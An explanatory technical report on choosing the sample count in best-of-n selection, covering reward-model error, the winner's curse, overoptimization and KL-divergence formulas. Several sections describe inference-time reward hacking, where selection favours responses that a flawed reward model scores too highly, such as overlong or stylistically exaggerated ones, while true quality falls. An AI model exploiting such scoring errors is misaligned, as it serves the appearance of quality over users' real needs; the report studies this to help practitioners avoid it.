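# Choosing n in best-of-n selection with an imperfect reward model

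## Best-of-n selection and the decision about n

A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get a different response on each run, and some responses are better than others. Best-of-n selection draws n independent responses to one prompt, scores each with a second model, called a reward model, and keeps the response with the highest score. Developers use the method to improve a finished model's responses without retraining it and to make training data for other models.

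Choosing n is difficult because the reward model's scores are only estimates. If they were exact, generating more responses could never make the result worse, and one would stop when the expected gain no longer justified the extra computing time. But errors in the scores do not average out when one always keeps the highest-scoring response, so a large n can return a response that scores very well but is worse than what a smaller n would have returned.

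### One prompt, from draws to winner

The base model is the model that generates the n candidates at a stated sampling temperature. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely next tokens, with lower temperatures favoring them more, so the same network at two temperatures counts as two base models. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) write the procedure as a five-line algorithm: fix n and the base model, draw n responses independently, score each one, find the highest score, and return the response that has it. Selection doesn't change the base model. It returns a response that the base model could have written in a single draw, so it only changes how often each response comes out.

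In a typical configuration, described in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), the base model generates 16 responses per prompt at temperature 1, each up to 2,048 tokens long, and 20 reward models each select one response.

Each candidate has a true reward, which is the quality one cares about, and a reward-model score, which determines the winner. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example in which four candidates for one prompt have true rewards of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the reward-model scores rank the candidates correctly, best-of-4 returns 0.90. If all four scores are equal, the choice is random and the expected true reward is about 0.74, the same as for a single draw from the four, which would take a quarter of the generation compute. If the last candidate scores highest,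 best-of-4 returns 0.68, which is worse than the expected reward without selection.

### Where the reward-model score comes from

Few people can say how good a response is on a scale from 0 to 100, but most can say which of two responses they prefer. Reward models learn from these comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and recommends checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second response.

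The usual way to turn many such choices into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training searches for the scoring function that makes people's actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, as Liu and colleagues describe, developers take a trained language model, replace the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons.

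The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to all the scores for a prompt changes nothing. A score of 3 on one prompt and a score of 1 on another therefore do not show that the first response is better. This does not affect best-of-n selection, because its candidates all answer the same prompt, but it is a problem when averaging scores over prompts or setting a fixed score as a target. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) avoids the problem by replacing each score with its score quantile, the probability that a fresh response from the base model to the same prompt would score lower. A response with a score quantile of 0.95 outscores 95% of what the base model writes for that prompt.

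### Why it is only an estimate

Some of the error is already in the comparisons. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 response pairs on legal questions, people relabelled 5% of the pairs without seeing the earlier labels, and agreement was around 80%. This figure is rough because it rests on fewer than 70 pairs from a single field, labelled with a written rubric. Disagreement may come from differences in annotators' expertise and values as well as from carelessness, and a single score blends those differences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also questions whether annotators always hold a stable preference for the task to record. It argues that this assumption holds better for some tasks, contents and annotators than for others, and that the field has no good tools yet for finding out which.

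A reward model makes more errors on responses unlike those it was trained on. Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, the share of response pairs that they rank in the same order as the true reward does. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that accuracy on a public benchmark can be misleading when the prompts or model responses in actual use differ much from those in the benchmark. For best-of-n selection, the relevant accuracy is on pairs of responses from one base model to users' prompts, and these responses tend to resemble each other more than responses from different models do.

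Error rates vary a lot between reward models and between types of prompt. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models on pairs for which a human voter had picked a clear winner. On 376 general prompts, the publicly available model agreed with the voter 59.6% of the time and the proprietary one 74.2%, where chance is 50%. On 120 mathematics prompts, the figures were 70.8% and 87.5%.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much error selection will introduce. Liu and colleagues point out that the error that matters after optimization is the error on the chosen response. A reward model can be right about nearly all responses but score a few bad ones far too high, and picking the maximum tends to select those few. They give repetitive, overlong and stylistically exaggerated responses as typical examples.

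Observing any of this requires a measurement of the true reward. The three common ways to get one are to ask people, to run a correctness check, and to use a much stronger model as a grader. People are slow and expensive, and they disagree, as noted above. Correctness checks work for mathematics and code but cover little of what makes an explanation or a letter good. The stronger model is cheap and general, but it is still a reward model, though a better one, and makes errors of its own. If it and the reward model used for selection both score long answers too highly, the measurement will miss that fault. Where a correctness check is practical to run on every candidate, one can select with the check itself, which avoids most of the trouble with estimated scores.

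### Language models as graders

A general-purpose language model can replace the purpose-trained reward model. It grades each candidate response to the prompt according to written instructions, and the grade serves as the reward-model score. In the reference setup that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria. The grader marks each criterion true or false, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. They use such grades both as a training signal and to pick winners in best-of-n selection, and find that selection improves the responses.

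Neither purpose-trained reward models nor general models used as graders are better in every domain. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ranked both types on one benchmark, most of which requires picking the one right response out of four, so a random pick succeeds 25% of the time. The top entry, a purpose-trained reward model with only 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% over six domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a grader, averaged 79.5% but did better on mathematics, with 89.8% against 77.6%. These models date from mid-2025, and the order will have changed since. For someone who has to pay for n scores per prompt, the more useful finding is that a small trained model could compete with a far larger general one.

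Graders are also prone to ties. Landesberg had GPT-5 (the August 2025 version) grade four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The grades took only about 20 distinct values, and two thirds of the comparisons between similar candidates were ties. Across the whole dataset, the grades correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, which many teams would accept, but most of that came from agreement about which prompts had good responses in general. Within a single prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and best-of-4 selection captured 21.0% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have achieved. Two of the four candidates shared a model and instructions, one came from the same model under other instructions, and one came from a larger model, so the 21.0% figure may not carry over to ordinary best-of-n, where candidates are more similar.

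Asking the grader which of two responses is better removes most ties. In the same study, on 7,000 pairs, this raised the captured share from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 deliberately easy pairs inflate both figures and the advantage did not always hold in stricter best-of-4 tests. Finding a winner among n responses through pairwise verdicts takes n − 1 comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) runs them in sequence, comparing the best response so far with the next one in a shuffled list. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a knockout tournament that starts with eight responses in four random matches. With eight responses, the tournament needs three rounds and the sequence needs seven steps, which matters if a user is waiting. Neither method produces scores, so neither can be used to estimate score quantiles.

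### Serving the winner or training on it

If the service sends the winner straight to the user, every request requires n generations and n scorings. A server with spare capacity can generate the candidates in parallel because they are independent, but the user still waits longer than for a single response. Jacobson and colleagues explain that a batch is ready only when its longest response is, and the longest of 16 responses tends to be longer than the longest of 4. On a full server, some candidates also have to queue.

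The other use is to put the winner into a training set. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a simple version, which samples several completions with enough randomness to get variety, keeps the top one, and fine-tunes the model on the prompt and that completion as if a person had written it. The winners can also be used to train a different model from the one that generated them. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), a teacher model writes several lines of reasoning about a customer's history, a frozen scoring model measures how much each one raises the probability of the item the customer chose, and the method rejects any that do not raise it. Training a model on selected responses so that it produces similar ones in a single draw is called distillation.

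With n = 16, building a training set from 50,000 prompts takes 800,000 generations once, while serving a million requests a day takes 16 million generations every day. Considering compute alone, n can be much higher for training data. However, the trained model learns the selection errors along with the quality. An operator who serves winners directly and finds that n was too large can lower it the same day, but a model that has learned to write overlong responses will keep writing them until someone retrains it.

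### What changes with n, and the order of the decisions

Three quantities move as n grows, and the choice of n is a choice among their combinations.

- The true reward of the winner usually rises at first, by less with each added sample. With an imperfect reward model it may then level off, or turn down. Overoptimization is the range of n in which the reward-model score still rises while the true reward falls.
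- The gap between the winner's reward-model score and its true reward tends to widen, because selection favours candidates with lucky errors (the winner's curse). One can measure this gap only after putting both on a common scale.
- The divergence from the base model rises. Researchers measure it as KL divergence, a number in nats for how far the distribution of selected responses lies from the distribution of ordinary ones.

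Best-of-n selection automatically produces only one measurement, the reward-model score, which rises with n whether or not the responses get better. Every other measurement takes extra work, which a practitioner encounters in roughly the following order.

1. A starting range for n. The experiments above use 4, 8 and 16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives roughly 64 to 256 as the region beyond which reward-model errors dominate and accuracy stalls or drops, a rule of thumb that cannot hold for every reward model. For a live service the acceptable wait may set the limit long before that.
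2. A check of the reward model. Public benchmarks help to draw up a shortlist: across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark average and the results of best-of-16 selection with one base model. The decisive test uses one's own prompts, with several responses from one's own base model to each, and asks whether the top-scored response has a higher true reward than a random one. If it does not at n = 4, more samples are unlikely to be worth their cost.
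3. A measured curve of true reward against n. One large stored pool of responses per prompt, with scores and true rewards, is enough to compute the result for every smaller n, without a new round of generation for each value.
4. A sampling temperature. Higher temperatures give more varied candidates, hence more to select from, but often a lower average. A new temperature makes a new base model, and the curve from step 3 no longer applies to it.
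5. A selection rule. Taking the maximum is only the simplest rule. Khalaf and colleagues study a softer one that picks among the n candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to win, and Jacobson and colleagues draw a second batch only when the best score of the first is low enough to justify the extra wait. Someone whose curve turns down early can therefore change the rule before giving up samples.

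## How much each extra sample adds, and how much of it is error

A simple statistical model gives a first estimate of the gain from a larger n. In this model, the true rewards of the base model's responses to one prompt are normally distributed, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error to each. Real rewards fit this only roughly, but the calculation needs only n and the size of the errors, and it separates the winner's real improvement from the part of its higher score that is due to error.

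The units of reward are arbitrary, so let the true reward have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across responses to the prompt. The reward model scores each response as its true reward plus an error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. With s = 1, the errors vary as much as the true reward. The error is independent of the true reward, so their variances add and the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²).

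### The highest of n scores

Let m(n) be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the winner's reward-model score is m(n) × √(1 + s²) above the mean score.

| n | m(n) | Added by the last doubling | Upper bound √(2 ln n) | Winner's average score quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 1.67 | 0.800 |
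| 8 | 1.42 | 0.39 | 2.04 | 0.889 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 2.35 | 0.941 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.30 | 2.63 | 0.970 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.27 | 2.88 | 0.985 |

(The additions come from unrounded values.) Each doubling of n adds less than the one before and takes twice as many additional samples. Going from 16 to 32 samples raises m(n) by 17%, and doubling the gain of best-of-16 would take nearly 3,000 samples.

The last column holds for any distribution of scores, normal or not, as long as no two scores tie. On average, n random draws split the range of quantiles into n + 1 equal parts, so the highest draw's average quantile is n/(n + 1).

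An extra sample changes the outcome only if it outscores all n before it, which has probability 1/(n + 1). The 17th sample has a 1 in 17 chance of winning and raises m(n) by about 0.03. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the value of an extra sample without assuming any particular shape of error. That value depends on how much the true reward rises with the score around the score quantile 1 − 1/n. At n = 16, the next sample is worth having only if true reward rises with score among responses near the 94th percentile of scores and above.

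*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) includes an example that illustrates how rarely the winner changes at large n. The experiments used small GPT-3-style models, with a larger reward model in place of human judges to supply the true reward. One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10 the winner was a sponge, with a reward-model score of 0.23 and a true reward of 0.48. At n = 100 an answer about a tornado won, with a reward-model score of 0.90 and a true reward of −0.34. The same answer still won at n = 1,000, after 900 more samples. Results for single prompts are erratic, as Gao and colleagues point out, and only averages over many prompts show a clean trend.

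The bound √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm, often appears in place of m(n) because it is easy to compute. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a short argument that proves it. For any positive number t, e^(t·m(n)) is at most the average of e^(t·max), because the exponential function curves upward. That average is at most n·e^(t²/2), because the maximum is one of n draws and each draw contributes e^(t²/2) on average. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

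m(n) ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). The bound captures the slow growth but is a poor estimate for the values of n that most people use. At n = 4 it is 62% too high and at n = 64 still 23% too high.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

A high score can come from a good response, a lucky error or some of each. When both parts are normal and independent, the expected split follows their variances. Gao and colleagues prove this in an appendix, and in the units used here the result is

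expected true reward, given a score c = c / (1 + s²)

This is regression towards the mean: responses with extreme scores are, on average, less extreme in true reward. Multiplying the winner's average score by 1/(1 + s²) gives its average true reward:

true gain = m(n) / √(1 + s²) = m(n) × ρ

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the reward-model score and the true reward. To convert the gain into real units, such as points on a rating scale, multiply it by the standard deviation of the true reward among the base model's responses to one prompt. If those responses are all about equally good, no value of n will add much.

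With s = 1 and n = 16, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above the mean. Half of that, 1.25, is true reward, and the other half is error. If the scores had no error, the selected response's true reward would be 1.77 above the mean on average, so the errors lower it by 0.52.

An error shared by all responses to a prompt does not change which one wins, so s includes only errors that differ between those responses, and ρ must be the correlation within a prompt. In the normal-error model, ρ is also the share of the possible improvement that selection achieves. In Landesberg's experiment with GPT-5 as grader, the within-prompt correlation was 0.27, which would imply a share of 27%. The measured share was 21.0%, which is fair agreement given the many ties and the mixed origin of the candidates.

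### The winner's curse

The name for this overstatement comes from auctions. As Khalaf and colleagues explain, each bidder submits an estimate of an item's value, and the highest bid tends to be an overestimate, so the winner overpays. Suppose ten firms bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them. Their bids differ only because their estimates do, so the firm with the most optimistic error wins. Best-of-n selection is less extreme because the responses do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real.

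Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Someone who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, trace this to Harrison and March in 1984 and Smith and Winkler in 2006. The same arithmetic appeared earlier in animal breeding, in the breeder's equation, which they trace to 1937. It predicts that the offspring of selected parents keep only a fraction of their parents' advantage. That fraction is heritability, which corresponds to 1/(1 + s²) here.

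*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with experiments that compare several treatments, lists definitions of the curse from the literature that give different sizes. One subtracts the true value of the selected option from its estimate, which in the worked case gives 2.50 − 1.25 = 1.25. Another subtracts the true value of the best available option, which gives 2.50 − 1.77 = 0.73. This report uses the former. *Valuing Winners* also notes that a decision maker's regret depends only on which option is selected, not on its estimate. In best-of-n, correcting the winner's score therefore need not improve the response. In the normal-error model, multiplying every score by 1/(1 + s²) removes the overstatement, but the same response wins because the order of the scores doesn't change.

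Hu and Tang tested how well the normal-error calculation predicts the size of the curse. The candidates were four new versions of a language model's instruction, written by the model itself. The procedure scored each on a small set of questions and kept the best. Hu and Tang also scored the candidates on 600 separate questions to estimate their true effects. With 16 questions for selection, the winner's real advantage over the average candidate was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage. The normal-error calculation predicted this ratio with a mean error of 0.064, but overestimated it when a few candidates were extremely bad.

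They then compared the predictions with results from 72 instruction changes, each the first in an ordinary run. Selection on 16 questions overstated the gain by an average of 9.1 percentage points, and the prediction was 9.0. With 64 questions, the average was 3.2 points and the prediction was 3.8. The predictions were less accurate for individual settings than on average. In one setting, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0.

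This was a favourable test, though, because the errors came from using a small sample of questions. Such errors are close to normal and shrink as the sample grows. A trained reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring it again does not reduce the error. Its errors also come from what it learned, and they may not be normally distributed.

### A growing error does not by itself lower the true reward

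With s = 1, the winner's score overstates its true reward by 0.40 at n = 2 and by 1.66 at n = 64. In this model the true gain also grows from 0.40 to 1.66, so the growing error does not mean that a large n must eventually do harm. For every n, error makes up s²/(1 + s²) of the winner's lead in score, or half when s = 1.

The same holds for a much worse reward model. With s = 3, nine tenths of the winner's lead is error. At n = 64 the reward model overstates the winner's reward by 6.67, but the true gain is still 0.74, up from 0.56 at n = 16. The extra samples add little, but they do not make the response worse. A widening gap between reward-model score and true reward therefore does not show that n is too large; only a fall in true reward would.

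Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their formula. If normal, independent errors were the only problem, the true reward would always rise with the reward-model score. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so other kinds of error had to be present. Gui and colleagues extend the result to errors that are independent of the true reward and have a log-concave distribution. With such errors, the expected true reward never falls as n grows, whatever the distribution of the true reward. A log-concave distribution is one whose log density never curves upward, which keeps very large errors rare. Normal and Laplace distributions are both log-concave, though the Laplace has somewhat fatter tails.

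In practice, accuracy can fall as n grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% with one reward model and had fallen to 71.5% at n = 512. A fall like this requires a different kind of error, such as occasional enormous errors or errors that are larger on bad responses.

### More samples or a better reward model

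The true gain is m(n) × ρ, so one can raise it through n or through the reward model. Published evaluations usually report accuracy on pairs instead of ρ, but in the normal-error model one determines the other:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to s = 1. The table gives the true gain in standard deviations of true reward.

| Accuracy on pairs from the base model | ρ | Share of the winner's lead that is error | True gain, n = 4 | True gain, n = 16 | True gain, n = 64 |
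| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.31 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 65% | 0.61 | 1.04 | 1.38 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 35% | 0.83 | 1.43 | 1.90 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 10% | 0.98 | 1.68 | 2.23 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

Best-of-4 with a 75% accurate reward model beats best-of-64 with a 60% accurate one. Around n = 16, improving accuracy from 75% to 80% helps about as much as doubling n. When people supply the labels, their inconsistency lowers the measured accuracy, so the table somewhat understates the gain.

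The table requires the reward model's accuracy on the base model's own responses, which can differ a lot from its accuracy on a public dataset. Razin and colleagues trained several reward models, using a stronger reward model to supply the true reward. One, trained without any responses from the base model, ranked 76.2% of pairs correctly on a public dataset but 58.7% of pairs from the base model. Another, trained only on the base model's responses, ranked 63.0% correctly on the public dataset and 66.0% from the base model. Razin and colleagues did not use these models for best-of-n, but the formula gives rough estimates of the true gain at n = 16. For the first reward model, the estimate is 1.29 using its accuracy on the public dataset, but 0.48 using its accuracy on the base model's responses. The second would gain 0.85, despite its lower accuracy on the public dataset.

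The amount of training data limits the gain too. Aouad and colleagues model best-of-n and similar methods as choosing among independent normal draws with the help of M pairwise comparisons. The comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, of which only a share p is relevant to any one prompt. Even perfect use of the data can only find the best of those, so the expected gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. Beyond some point, drawing more samples no longer helps because the reward model has had too little training data to tell the best ones apart. They tested how the gain grows with M by training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter one. The square root of the logarithm of M fitted the results closely. Collecting more comparisons therefore has diminishing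 returns, much as raising n does.

### Is the more accurate reward model always the better one?

Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model ranks every pair of responses to a prompt correctly, no other reward model gives a higher expected true reward in best-of-n selection, for any base model and any n. This is because the highest-scoring of the n responses is then also the one with the highest true reward. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect this selection, but it does affect reinforcement learning. They show that training a language model with a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores barely differ can be slower than training it with a less accurate one.

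Even with perfect selection, the gain from extra samples can shrink quickly. When answers are either right or wrong, perfect selection succeeds whenever at least one of the n samples is right. If each sample is independently right with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A base model that is right 40% of the time reaches 87% at n = 4 and 98% at n = 8, while one that is right 1% of the time reaches only 47% at n = 64.

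The proof does not cover comparisons between two imperfect reward models. In the normal-error model, the more accurate one is always at least as good, because accuracy and ρ rise together. Without the assumption of normal errors, the more accurate one can do worse. Suppose a base model has ten equally likely responses with true rewards from 1 to 10. Reward model A ranks them correctly, except that it gives the worst response the top score, so it ranks 80% of pairs correctly. Reward model B gives the best response the top score and ranks the other nine in reverse order, so it ranks 20% of pairs correctly. At n = 2, the average true reward is 6.25 with A and 4.75 with B, against 5.5 for a single draw. At n = 64, A almost always returns the worst response and B almost always returns the best.

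The example is artificial, but a milder version appears in simulations by Gui and colleagues, where the errors were normally distributed but larger on worse responses. In one setting the reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, yet the true reward still began to fall before n = 512. Accuracy weights all pairs equally, but at n = 64 nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores.

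## How far a given n moves the output distribution

The true gain from a larger n depends on the quality of the reward model, but how far selection moves the output distribution from the base model's usually depends on n alone. This distance matters because the base model has many abilities that the reward model does not score, and a small distance suggests that selection has left them mostly intact. Papers on overoptimization also plot output quality against this distance instead of n, so using their curves requires converting between the two.

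### KL divergence

Suppose the base model has only two possible responses to a prompt, A and B, and writes each half of the time. The reward model scores A higher. Best-of-2 returns B only if both draws are B, so it returns A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. Selection has made A 1.5 times as likely as before and B half as likely. KL divergence (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler) is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios, weighted by how often selection returns each response:

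0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 = 0.13 nats

For any prompt x, let p(y|x) be the probability that the base model writes response y and pₙ(y|x) the probability that best-of-n returns it. Then

KL = Σ pₙ(y|x) × ln( pₙ(y|x) / p(y|x) )

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. At 1 nat, the returned response is typically about 2.7 times as likely under selection as under the base model. For a set of prompts, one averages the KL divergences of the individual prompts.

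### The value for best-of-n

Nobody can list all possible responses to a real prompt, but score quantiles make the sum easy to compute. Assume for now that the base model never writes the same response twice and that no two responses have the same score. The score quantile of a single draw is then equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile is below u only if all n draws are below u, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's quantile therefore has the density

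n × uⁿ⁻¹

A single draw has a density of 1 everywhere, so selection multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u by this expression. At n = 16, the multiplier is 16 at a quantile of 1, 1 at a quantile of 0.83, and about 1/2,000 at the median. Best-of-16 makes the top 17% of responses more common and all others rarer.

KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, which means averaging ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. Since the winner's quantile is below u with probability uⁿ, the winner's value of uⁿ is itself uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The logarithm of such a number is −1 on average, so ln u averages −1/n, and

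KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This formula does not depend on the reward model, so a perfect reward model and one that always preferred the alphabetically last response would move the output distribution equally far.

| n | KL (nats) | KL added by the last doubling | True gain added by the last doubling, perfect reward model | True gain per added nat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 2.92 |
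| 4 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The gains are in standard deviations of true reward and come from the normal model of the previous section. An imperfect reward model would lower them but not the KL divergence. Each further doubling of n adds close to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence and increases the gain by less each time. Gao and colleagues, who used the formula to plot their results, went up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

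The formula applies to selection among whole responses. Some systems instead generate a response in blocks, drawing n versions of each block and keeping the best before continuing. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence is then at most the value from the formula times the average number of blocks. With an average of ten blocks and n = 4, the bound is 6.4 nats, which is more than the formula gives for best-of-1,000 on whole responses.

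### Repeated responses

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is an upper bound, because a real model can write the same response more than once. A response with probability 0.1 takes up a tenth of the quantile scale. The factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ rises across that tenth, but selection multiplies the response's single probability by the factor's average there. Replacing a varying factor by its average always lowers the KL divergence. In the example with responses A and B, the formula gives 0.19 nats for best-of-2, but the true value is 0.13. As n grows, the true value approaches ln 2 = 0.69, because selection can at most return A every time, while the formula's value grows without limit.

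The error of the formula is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws from the base model are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore practically exact for answers of several paragraphs, but it can be far off for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested four prompts with Gemma 9B, a small open model. The formula was clearly too high by around n = 20 on the two prompts with the most predictable answers, one of which asked for the capital of France. They picked these prompts by hand and used the base model's log-probability as the score. This makes the error large because the most probable of the n responses always wins.

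For short answers they propose a better estimate, which uses ε, the base model's probability of writing the winning response:

(1 − ε)ⁿ × [ln n + (n − 1) × ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] × ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

The estimate is the average of this expression over the winning response to each prompt. When ε is tiny, the expression reduces to the usual formula. The estimate closely followed the exact KL divergence in the paper's simulations. The paper conjectures that the estimate's average is never below the true value, which held in tens of thousands of random tests but has not been proven there.

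### Tied scores and coarse graders

Different responses with the same score have the same effect as repeated responses. If ties are broken at random, selection cannot favor one tied response over another, so the whole group behaves like one response with a large probability. Beirami and colleagues assume in their proof that every response has its own score, but Mroueh (2024) derived the same bound without this assumption in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*.

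Ties matter most when a language model is the grader, because it often gives only a few distinct grades. Suppose a grader passes a tenth of the responses to a prompt and fails the rest. The chance that n draws contain at least one pass is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 90% at n = 22. As n grows further, selection approaches a random choice among the passing responses. Each of them is then ten times as likely as before, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats.

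| n | Chance that the winner has a pass | KL with the pass/fail grader | KL according to the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 34% | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 81% | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| 22 | 90% | 1.76 | 2.14 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 2.29 | 3.17 |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 2.30 | 4.55 |

Adding grades below the top one would change the middle of the table but not the limit. At n = 16, if a tenth of responses still received the top grade, the KL divergence could rise from 1.42 nats to at most 1.76.

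Going from 64 to 256 samples barely helps or hurts here. The true reward of the winner settles at the average true reward of the responses that get the top grade, so overoptimization stops. An operator can estimate this limit from the share ε of the base model's responses that get the top grade, because about 2.3/ε samples are enough to find one 90% of the time. For an easy prompt on which half of the responses get the top grade, four samples are enough. The share differs between prompts, so a single n can be larger than necessary on easy prompts and too small on hard ones.

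The same limit applies to correctness checks. If the base model solves a problem 40% of the time, selecting a correct solution moves the output distribution by at most ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the limit is 4.6 nats.

The KL divergence may level off as n grows and then rise again if the top-scoring response is very rare. Beirami and colleagues simulated a model with five possible responses. The highest-scoring one had a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four were equally likely. The KL divergence levelled off early, near ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats, and rose again when n reached about 10,000 and selection began to find the rare response. In practice, such a response could be an excellent answer or one that the reward model scores far too highly.

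Random variation in the grades also keeps the true value below what the formula gives. If a language model grades the same response 70 on one run and 80 on the next, the selection is partly random, and random selection does not change the output distribution.

### How good is the trade?

Methods other than best-of-n can also produce high-scoring responses. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) identifies which method most improves the win rate for a given KL divergence. The win rate is the probability that the new response beats a fresh single draw from the base model. It equals the average score quantile, so it is n/(n + 1) for best-of-n.

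For a given KL divergence from the base model, the method with the highest win rate against a single base-model sample multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(c × u), where u is the score quantile and the constant c sets the KL divergence. Best-of-n uses the factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ instead and has nearly the same win rate. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the best possible method with the same KL divergence wins 67.6%. At n = 16, both win 94.1% of the time.

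The first two assumptions behind this result are that the base model's responses are varied enough to treat their scores as continuous, and that no two responses have the same score. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch show that the error from these assumptions is small when every response has a low probability, much as Beirami and colleagues do for the KL formula.

The third assumption is that the scores used for selection are the true reward. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) stress in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* that results with a learned reward model depend heavily on its quality. In the normal-error model, if the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, best-of-16 wins 94% of comparisons on the reward-model score but about 83% on the true reward. If the reward model ranks 60% of pairs correctly, best-of-16 wins about 65% on the true reward. The KL divergence is 1.84 nats in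 both cases.

The fourth assumption is that only the win rate matters, which counts a slightly better response the same as a much better one. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch say that win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale. If the goal is the highest average reward, the best method multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward instead of its reward quantile. For normally distributed rewards, this shifts the whole distribution upwards, and the largest possible gain is √(2 × KL) standard deviations. At n = 16, best-of-n gains 1.77 standard deviations, while the largest possible gain at the same KL divergence is 1.92. For n between 2 and 64, best-of-n achieves 91% to 93% of the possible gain, so it is still good but no longer nearly optimal.

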